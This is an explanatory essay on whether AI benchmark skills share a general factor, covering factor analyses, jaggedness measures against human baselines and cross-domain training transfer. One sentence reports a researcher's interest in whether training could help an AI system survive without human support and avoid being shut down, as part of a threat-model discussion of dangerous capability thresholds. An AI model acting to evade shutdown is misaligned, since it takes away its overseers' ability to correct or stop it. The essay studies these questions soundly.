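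More recent data suggest that the general factor is still strong. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. The main sample has 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu then adjusted every benchmark for release date, having written down in advance that a fall of at least 15 percentage points in the first factor's share would count as large.

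The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. These are percentages of the variance that three extracted factors have in common, so their level is not comparable with that of Krakauer's figures, which are percentages of all variance. The change is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24 points, from 90%. Parallel analysis supported exactly one factor before and after the adjustment.

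Zhu also predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agent work. Release date and model scale together predicted 46% of the variance, while a model's average on the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77%. Replacing the average with three factors raised this only to 81%, and two of the four prediction methods did worse with the factors. A model's results on other tests therefore predict these scores much better than its release date and scale do, and the average captures most of the predictive information in those results.

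### Negative correlations that the method creates

Krakauer's data appear to contain trade-offs between skills. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on his five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain in one skill at the expense of another.

However, the subtraction would produce an average close to this whatever the models were like. When all the loadings are equal, the first component is proportional to the sum of the standardised scores, so the five remainders left after removing it must add up to zero for every model. If one is high, the others must on average be low. If the remainders have similar variances, their average correlation is close to −1/(*K* − 1) for *K* tests, which is −0.25 for five. Krakauer's loadings are nearly equal, and his average of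 −0.24 is very close to that.

He also reports that, among four benchmarks, four of the six pairs were negatively correlated in both periods he compared, and he takes this as a sign that the trade-offs are real. With four tests, the expected average correlation is −0.33, so most pairs should be negative in any period.

Individual correlations can still be informative if they are far from the expected average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59 after the subtraction, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. This suggests that some pairs of tests share a narrower skill. But these correlations describe only the 10% of variance that the first component left over. When Krakauer removed just the trend, arithmetic and science correlated at +0.47, so models that were good at one for their release date tended to be good at the other.

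### Model size and shared base models

Kearns measured the effect of model size using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. He fitted an S-shaped curve to predict scores on each set from model size, then correlated the models' deviations from these curves. The average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative.

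If we replace date with size in the formula for a shared trend, this fall implies that size accounts for about 31% of a typical test's variance and about half of the raw correlation. The other half could come partly from the amount and quality of the training data, since Kearns measured size only by the number of parameters.

Kearns argues that the general factor is an illusion caused by model size. A standard factor analysis of his data gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance. When he included size and allowed for S-shaped curves, that factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But the S-shaped version without size gave almost the same split, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split came from changing the shape of the curves. Size also explained only 47% of the differences between models on the original dominant factor.

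Even if model size correlated perfectly with the general factor, the factor could still be real. Making a model larger may improve a general ability that raises its scores, in which case controlling for size also removes some of the variation in that ability.

Model size affects some skills more than others, and its effect changes over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the score that the best 2% of models of a given size could reach at different dates. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark over the period studied. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, small models remained at a disadvantage.

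Another common cause is the base model. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most people who submit models to a public leaderboard take a base model that a company has already trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further. If one base model is better than another at both mathematics and following instructions, the many models fine-tuned from it will be too. The two skills will then correlate across the leaderboard even if improving one by fine-tuning does nothing for the other.

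Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to separate these effects. They started with a collection of more than 1,500 models scored on six benchmarks and compared those derived from four base models made by Meta and Alibaba. They assumed that hidden abilities determine benchmark scores in the same way for every base model, and that each ability may influence others further down a chain, though the strength of these influences can differ between base models. They searched for a set of abilities that fitted the models derived from all four.

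A causal chain of three abilities fitted well, running from general reasoning to following instructions to advanced mathematics. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on about 500 examples of following instructions, the models' mathematics scores improved. This supports the second link, though Jin and colleagues note that the models may only have become better at following the mathematics test's instructions. The first link is less secure, because when they added two more base models, the general reasoning ability turned into a contrast between reasoning and following instructions. The study suggests that some skills remain connected when the base model is held fixed, but it provides much less support for a single ability that raises all of them.

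### Why measured correlations can also be too low

Release date, size and base models tend to raise correlations. Measurement error lowers them, because part of each score is luck. Spearman's correction estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the share of its variance that is not error. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.73 implies a true correlation of 0.73/0.9, or about 0.81.

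This correction assumes that errors on the two tests are unrelated. All of Kearns's puzzles were multiple-choice, so a model that was bad at this format could lose marks on every set, which would raise the correlations instead of lowering them. The method can also overshoot, as it did when Spearman's own corrected values came out above 1.

Measurement error lowers the observed correlation more when the models in a sample have similar abilities. On a test of 250 questions, the usual length of the puzzle sets that Kearns used, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's reliability is 0.91, and two such tests with a true correlation of 0.8 would have an observed correlation of 0.73. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the reliability falls to 0.62 and the observed correlation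 to 0.49. Studies of only the best recent models can therefore make skills look more independent than they are.

Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to the maximum, have the same problem. Krakauer estimates that scores on MMLU, one of the tests in his comparison of periods, level off at about 94%. When several models are close to that limit, their order depends mostly on luck and mistakes in the answer key, even if their knowledge differs considerably. Zhu cites a review of 60 benchmarks which found that nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

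How developers choose which models to release may also reduce correlations. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests. If release requires a high total score, a model that is weak in mathematics will be released only if it is strong in something else. Skills would then be less correlated among released models than among all the models companies trained.

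### Which skills have benchmarks

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to score. Kearns's puzzles come from a set of 23 tasks that the designers chose from a collection of 204. Each task had to have more than 100 examples and answers that a computer could mark by exact match or multiple choice. The designers also kept only tasks on which no model had outperformed the average person. Running a long project or repairing a machine would fail the marking requirement, regardless of how those skills relate to the others.

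Analysts narrow the selection of tests further. Zhu left out a benchmark for agents because too few models had scores on it, and excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because including it would have reduced the sample from 96 to at most 66. Both choices were reasonable, but they removed tests that differed from the rest. Haznitrama and colleagues found their weakest correlation on an image test, so leaving such tests out probably makes the general factor look stronger.

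Developers also train their models for popular benchmarks, and Krakauer notes that this has no close parallel in studies of human intelligence. A high correlation among those benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence about a skill that no company has tried to improve.

### What the trend means for arrival times

Adjusting for release date makes sense for testing whether models that are good at one skill, compared with others released around the same time, are also good at another. But the gating argument concerns when AI systems will reach several thresholds, which depends partly on improvement over time. Zhu similarly notes that the adjustment removes real progress along with everything else that changed between releases.

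In the earlier example, the two skills were unrelated among models of the same age, but their average scores rose together. In the table's four-year sample, the averages rise by about 17 points a year. A typical deviation of 8 points therefore equals about half a year of progress, so the two skills would usually reach the same score within about a year of each other, even though their detrended correlation is zero.

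Krakauer found that scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and by 34 points a year on a mathematics benchmark. At those rates, a further 30 points would take more than three years on the first and less than 11 months on the second. Standardised scores hide this difference. Calculating the delay between two skills reaching their thresholds requires knowing how far each is from its threshold and how fast it is improving. Neither the raw nor the detrended correlation contains this information.

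The raw correlation is also a limited guide to whether skills will keep rising together. However many models a study includes, they all come from the same few years, so they amount to one observation of a joint rise. The raw correlation therefore cannot show whether two skills improved for a shared reason or for separate ones. The detrended correlation helps to distinguish these cases. If models that are better at one skill than expected for their release date also tend to be better than expected at another, as Krakauer found for his five benchmarks, then something besides release date connects the two skills. That connection makes them more likely to keep improving together, at least while developers continue to build models in similar ways.

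## How uneven models are when measured against people

Because factor studies cannot reveal a weakness that all the models share, measuring jaggedness requires a comparison with people.

### Where the term comes from

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues ran in 2023 with Boston Consulting Group. The journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, appeared in 2026. The 758 participants made up about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two sets of tasks and to one of three conditions: no AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4 with some training in how to prompt it.

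One set contained 18 tasks connected with launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and received marks about 32% higher from human graders. (The figure of 40% in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post by Mollick, comes from the 2023 working paper.)

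The other set asked which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. Notes from interviews with company insiders changed the answer, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and also received training. Graders found the AI users' recommendations more coherent, even when those recommendations were wrong.

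Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between tasks AI can and can't do well a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on either side of it. They showed that at least one realistic task lay outside the frontier. Their result doesn't show how common such tasks were, because they had designed the task so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would struggle, and had tested it beforehand to make sure. They also measured people working with GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone.

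In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve difficult mathematics problems but may wrongly answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on this unevenness. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, first standardise a model's score on each task *i*, with people instead of other models as the reference group:

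*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's score, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores on the same task. They then cap the values at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not dominate the result. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the capped values, *z*′ᵢ, across all *N* tasks:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*′ᵢ − mean of *z*′)² ].

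A model that outperforms people by the same margin on every task has an index of 0, as does one that underperforms them by the same margin on every task. The index therefore measures unevenness separately from overall ability.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract visual puzzles.

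| Model and test | People's mean | People's standard deviation | Model's score | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two values of *z*. The gap is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap is 1.82 and the index is 0.91. The newer model is less uneven because it improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

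Two tasks can illustrate the method but are too few to describe a model's capability profile, and the result depends heavily on the human baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from entrants in a selective competition, while the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults were the baseline for both tests, the mathematics values would almost certainly reach the limit of 3, because most adults could solve few of the problems. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, so both models would look considerably more uneven, although the newer one would still be less uneven than the older one.

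The tests also have maximum scores, which correspond to a *z* of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have an index of 0.47 instead of 0. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics, so its index may be lower partly because the competition was too easy to measure further progress.

### People are uneven too

No person is equally good at everything, so some unevenness in models is unremarkable. Morris and colleagues address this by comparing models with the average of many people. That average has an index of 0 by construction, but a real person does not. The correlation between people's scores on different tests determines how uneven a typical person is.

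If people's scores on different tests have a correlation of *r*, the average value of *J*² for an individual is

(1 − *r*)(*N* − 1)/*N*.

The highest figure Ilić and Gignac cite for the average correlation between human tests is roughly 0.5. At that correlation, a typical person would have an index of about 0.5 on two tests and 0.67 on ten. With ordinary adults as the baseline for both tests, Gemini 3 Pro's two values of *z* are at least 2.5 standard deviations apart. If human scores follow a normal distribution, about 1% of people have a gap that large. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap is at least 4 standard deviations, and fewer than one person in 10,000 would have a gap that large.

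A single model can be more uneven on these two tests than almost any person, even though test scores correlate more strongly across models than across people.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader profile. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human tests.

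| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is more than twice GPT-4's, but its scores are more spread out. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, whereas the Gemini models' scores became more even. The whole increase comes from long-term memory storage, on which both GPT models scored zero. Without that ability, the standard deviation would have stayed at about 2.6 or 2.7.

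Whether models are becoming more or less jagged can therefore depend on a single entry in the list of skills, and there is no agreed list. Morris and colleagues consider frameworks of ten to twenty cognitive abilities, a US government database of 232 work activities and a European one of about 14,000 skills. Each would give a different index for the same model.

The ten-ability scores can show where a model falls short of people, but not how far it exceeds them, because each ability is capped at 10 points. GPT-5 could become far better at mathematics than any person without its score changing.

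The human standard is also more demanding than it sounds. Full marks require mastery of every ability on the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this describes a highly proficient individual, not simply someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably score below 100. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not state whether a model counts as having an ability that it uses only when someone prompts it to.

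The zero for memory storage comes from tests of, for example, whether a model can recall the main conflict in a film that a user showed it the previous weekend. Users partly get around this weakness by giving the model long documents to reread each time, or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds disguise the problem and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But if a threshold is about what a system can accomplish, a workaround is as good as the missing ability whenever it works.

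In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The profile is therefore a year behind the best models, which may have different weaknesses.

### Rating the demands of tasks

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in Nature in 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a model by the demands of the tasks it can do instead of its distance from a human average. They wrote 18 rubrics for abilities such as attention, reasoning and subject knowledge. Each rubric rates how much of an ability a question requires, from 0 to 5. The project's home page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, reports 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers estimated the level of 15 language models on each scale by comparing the demands of the questions each model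 answered correctly with those it got wrong.

The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the team defined a moderate number of abilities in advance rather than extracting them from the scores afterwards, as in factor analysis. This keeps a weakness that all the models share visible, but it makes comparisons between abilities depend on the rubrics. A model at level 4 in knowledge and level 3 in attention is uneven only if the two rubrics use equivalent steps.

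Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Their predictions were better than those of systems trained on the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The models' strengths and weaknesses are therefore regular enough to help predict success on new questions. But this does not show that 18 abilities predict better than one, because the competing systems did not use a single ability score for each model. The questions also all come from existing benchmarks, so the profile would miss any skill that no benchmark requires.

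### Which weaknesses remain

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, contrasts two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right only about half the time. These results come from different models, but that does not weaken the gating argument, which concerns the best system for each skill.

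Newer results show that some well-known gaps have closed, though researchers have not retested every weakness on the latest models.

| Skill and test | Best AI result | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 | At least 97.5% (July 2026) | 64.2% on average | Closed |
| Unfamiliar games, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model (September 2026) | Can solve every game | Disputable |
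| Operating a computer, OSWorld | 66.3% (early 2026) | About 6 points higher | Small |
| Reading clocks, ClockBench | 50.1% (early 2026) | 90.1% | Large |

The figures for computers and clocks come from Stanford HAI, and the human average on ARC-AGI-1 comes from Morris and colleagues. The ARC Prize Foundation reported the ARC-AGI-1 result, which is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026). The best models are no longer weak at the puzzles that made Gemini 2.5 Pro look so uneven.

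ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its games test how a system deals with novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Both September scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026) and belong to the same OpenAI model. The lower one used the foundation's standard software, which it treats as the fair comparison between companies. The higher one used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. Whether a gap remains therefore depends on whether one measures the model or the whole system. The whole system matters more for judging when AI systems reach a dangerous threshold, because anyone deploying a model can add such software.

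Physical work was still a clear weakness in early 2026. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, compared with 89% in a simulated test of handling objects. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills out of their ten abilities, so even a perfect score on their profile would not show whether AI systems could maintain the machinery they depend on.

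### Reliability on long tasks

The length of task that models can complete has grown very quickly, but their success rate still falls faster than people's as tasks get longer. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares two time horizons for each model, the length of task it completes half the time (*t*₅₀) and the length it completes 80% of the time (*t*₈₀). If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, *t*₈₀/*t*₅₀ is ln(1/0.8)/ln 2, or about 0.32. A lower ratio means success falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

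For models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the ratio has stayed at about 0.2, while *t*₅₀ has risen from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people the ratio is 0.04. If success follows a Weibull curve, a common choice for data on failures over time, these ratios imply that on a task ten times as long as *t*₅₀, the models would succeed 3% of the time and people with the same *t*₅₀ would succeed 21% of the time. A constant risk of failure would give a success rate of 0.1%.

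These percentages are rough, because the human ratio and the latest model results come from different studies, and METR, which produces the time horizons, warned in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Still, although models can now do much longer tasks, the way their success rate falls as tasks get longer has not become noticeably more like people's.

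Mineault and colleagues attribute this partly to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising simple chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions. In one case Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had already loaded a chess library that could have detected the error, but did not use it to check the positions.

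They also list cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, common sense and emotional intelligence among the abilities that models still lack. The evidence for this is weaker than for clocks or household robots, because it comes from a classification of how thoroughly AI researchers have explored each ability, not how well models perform. They find that the tests developers publish with new models rarely cover these abilities, so it is hard to know how large the weaknesses are or whether newer models have overcome them.

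### Failures that researchers went looking for

Many of the best-known weaknesses come from researchers searching for tasks that models fail. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed their difficult task to be one that models would fail, and the designers of the puzzles that Kearns analysed discarded any task on which a model had beaten the average person. Mineault and colleagues warn that later models may no longer fail their chess example. Each case proves that a weakness existed, but together they exaggerate how uneven a model is across all its skills.

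Suppose, for example, that a model's values of *z* on 100 tasks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model does better than the average person on about 84 of the tasks, but its worst result will typically be around −1.5, which is below about 93% of people. A researcher looking for a striking failure will report that worst result.

The skills needed for a catastrophe are on the list regardless of whether models fail at them. If a route required five skills that were effectively a random draw from the same distribution, the weakest would on average have a *z* of about −0.2, slightly below the average person. A much larger gap is likely only if the route needs a skill that is unusually hard for AI systems. Physical maintenance may be one, given how poorly robots perform in ordinary homes.

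## Why skills improve together and why some fall behind

Release date and model size are shared causes of high scores, but Krakauer found that correlations stayed positive after he removed the time trend. Epoch AI considers two broader explanations for a strong general factor, one "deep" and the other "contingent".

In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem to have little in common. Any training that raises this ability improves the model on all of them. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all the work.

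Both explanations predict much the same table of benchmark scores. Suppose progress on any one of ten skills does nothing for the others, and every company divides its budget equally among them. A company with a larger budget will then have a model that scores higher on all ten tests, so the scores will correlate across companies. Controlling for release date would not remove this correlation, since companies that release models in the same month have different budgets.

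AI training has produced both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained mainly to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

### What the Claude models show

The borderline second component in Epoch AI's benchmark data may be evidence for the contingent explanation. It favours agent tasks over video and very advanced mathematics, with its largest positive weight (0.42) on simulated office work and its largest negative weight (−0.35) on video. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

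Anthropic's work on coding agents apparently did not make Claude equally strong in advanced mathematics, as it should have if a single ability determined performance in every skill.

This is weak evidence, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The component may be little more than noise, and a strong shared ability with slight differences between companies would explain it just as well. Filling in missing scores with estimates from similar models may also exaggerate the component. Those models often come from the same company, so a real difference on a few tests could carry over into the estimates for tests that some of them never took.

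Epoch AI regards developers' spending as potentially stronger evidence that ability in one field does not carry over to all the others. Companies are investing heavily in training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if it did. But they might buy the same tasks if each one improved many skills.

### Three explanations of human intelligence

Psychologists have faced the same problem for more than a century. Spearman attributed the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests to a single cause. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, independent causes could produce the same correlations.

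Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and that each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. If the tests use fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the processes, the expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂). A single general factor with loadings of √*p*₁ and √*p*₂ would give the same correlation, so factor analysis can't distinguish a general factor from many overlapping processes.

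A language model's skills may improve together because different tasks draw on some of the same abilities. A science question and a programming task both require a model to interpret instructions, keep track of quantities and avoid contradicting itself. Improving any of these abilities would raise both scores, even if no single ability underlies every task.

The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a later theory, called mutualism, in 2006. It starts with separate abilities that help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words. In a simple version of the model, each of ten skills settles at the person's own limit for that skill plus 7.5% of the level of each of the other nine. Even if the ten limits are unrelated, the final levels correlate at about 0.5. Something similar could happen in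 AI, since a model that writes good code can use it to check its mathematics.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and economist Robin Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Their disagreement depended partly on what intelligence is.

Yudkowsky saw intelligence as a general capacity to solve problems across many domains. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do a vast range of things that chimpanzees can't, including many that evolution never selected for. A modest improvement in design might therefore make an AI system better at almost everything. Hanson thought that an intelligent system gets most of its power from a large stock of specific knowledge and tools. Many people and firms would have to build that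 stock, so no single improvement would be decisive.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, after the program AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, because a fairly simple program had replaced centuries of human knowledge about the game. Hanson replied that a general system would need many tools of this kind, and that AlphaGo Zero was only one.

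Large language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One basic design and training method now handles a very wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But the models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and developers keep adding specialised data, which is closer to what Hanson described.

### Training one skill and testing another

Experiments can separate the explanations better than benchmark tables can. A researcher can train a model on one skill and measure whether others improve. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, agree that this kind of transfer would help settle their dispute about the pace of AI progress. Cotra, who worries about rapid progress, is especially interested in whether training on games, code and simulations would help an AI system make money, survive without human support and avoid being shut down. Narayanan,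 who expects gradual change, says substantial transfer to open-ended tasks would count against his view.

Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained separate copies on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, then tested every copy in all four domains.

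| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 points | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |
| Average gain from other domains, relative to training in the same domain | 82% | 50% | 11% | 12% |

The mathematics results seem to fit the deep explanation, because training on anything helped almost as much as training on mathematics, while the results for logic and puzzles seem to fit the contingent one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in its original training but little logic of this kind, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical skill.

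Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar division with two larger Qwen models and six domains. Training on other domains improved the models at mathematics, code and science, but much less at logic, predicting the output of programs, and answering questions about tables. In mathematics and code, this training readily raised scores on easy tests but helped considerably less on harder ones.

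The domain that benefits most from training on other domains varies between studies, however. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated statistical lower bounds on accuracy for models trained on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning. Nine of the 12 combinations of different training and test domains improved on the original model, but mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on another, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found.

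### How much of the transfer is real

Some of these gains probably have little to do with the skill being tested. On the science test that Yang and colleagues used, random guessing scores 25%, but their model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

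Cheng and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning raised mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. The effect is much stronger in Qwen models than in others. If a model can improve at mathematics without useful feedback, its improvement after logic training does not show that logic and mathematics share an ability.

Format can also make transfer look weaker than it is. Cheng and colleagues tested models on logic-grid puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored about 1%, compared with 39% for a model of the same size trained on all six domains. Larger mathematics-trained models did no better. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which used similar puzzles and the same small base model, the score rose from 0.3% to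 21% after training on mathematics and to 31% after training on code. A version that the developer had already trained to follow instructions scored 31.5% without further training, so the scores near zero probably reflect unusable answers more than poor logic.

The version that already follows instructions is therefore a better guide to transfer. When Li and colleagues trained it on code, its score rose from 69% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark and from 10% to 18% on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Training directly on those puzzles raised the puzzle score to 99%. Training on one set of mathematics problems raised the model's average puzzle score from 21% to 27% but lowered its average coding score from 73% to 66%. Transfer between domains was mostly positive but small compared with the effect of direct training.

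The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions written by a stronger model. Both copies reached at least 85% on a mathematics benchmark, up from 60%.

The two copies scored differently outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the coding score from 30% to 41% and left the instruction-following score at about 70%. Imitation lowered the coding score to 22% and the instruction-following score to 42%. Two models with the same ability in mathematics can therefore have very different capability profiles, which is hard to explain if a single ability determines every score.

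### Evidence from agents

Agent tasks provide better evidence for a general ability. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 31% to 43% on a benchmark that tests adding features to existing software. On another, which tests building complete software systems that may take hours to build, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, although no training task was nearly that long.

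When the original model failed to add a feature, it had usually come close, and in half of these attempts it passed at least 86% of the tests of the requested behaviour. On tasks that only the trained model solved, Mehta and colleagues found that it was better at covering every requirement, testing its work and keeping existing functions intact. They conclude that the model learned how to finish a job more than it learned new facts about programming. These habits could also help with many tasks besides programming.

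In related work, the same group trained a model on office tasks that included no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from evidence that its data have wide effects.

Other papers also report that training on one kind of task improved performance on others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that improved in mathematics and general reasoning after large-scale training on coding agents. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), models that learned to use a computer while working on general problems also improved at software engineering. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a small model trained on games improved by 21.8% in algebra, even though it remained poor at the games.

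The experiments support both explanations in part. Following instructions, working through a problem and checking the result help with many tasks, so improving them raises many scores at once. Specialised skills that are rare in the original training data improve much more when models are trained on them directly. Most of the detailed comparisons use models far smaller than the best current systems, and larger models may transfer more from one skill to another.

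### Why particular skills lag

If some skills need their own training, they will fall behind wherever that training is difficult or expensive. Toner gives four reasons for lasting jaggedness.

- **Results that are hard to check.** Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can quickly tell success from failure, as it can in mathematics and programming. A business strategy may take years to prove itself, and there is no obvious way to score a plan for a child's summer camps.
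- **Context that is hard to put into text.** A programmer can paste a body of code into a model. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages research grants at a university. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, know which official guidance is out of date, and build relationships with the people who can approve an exception.
- **Adversaries.** Nobody is trying to mislead a scientist's AI assistant, but a system on the open web may face hackers, and a military system certainly has opponents. It can perform well in ordinary tests and still fail when someone is looking for its weaknesses.
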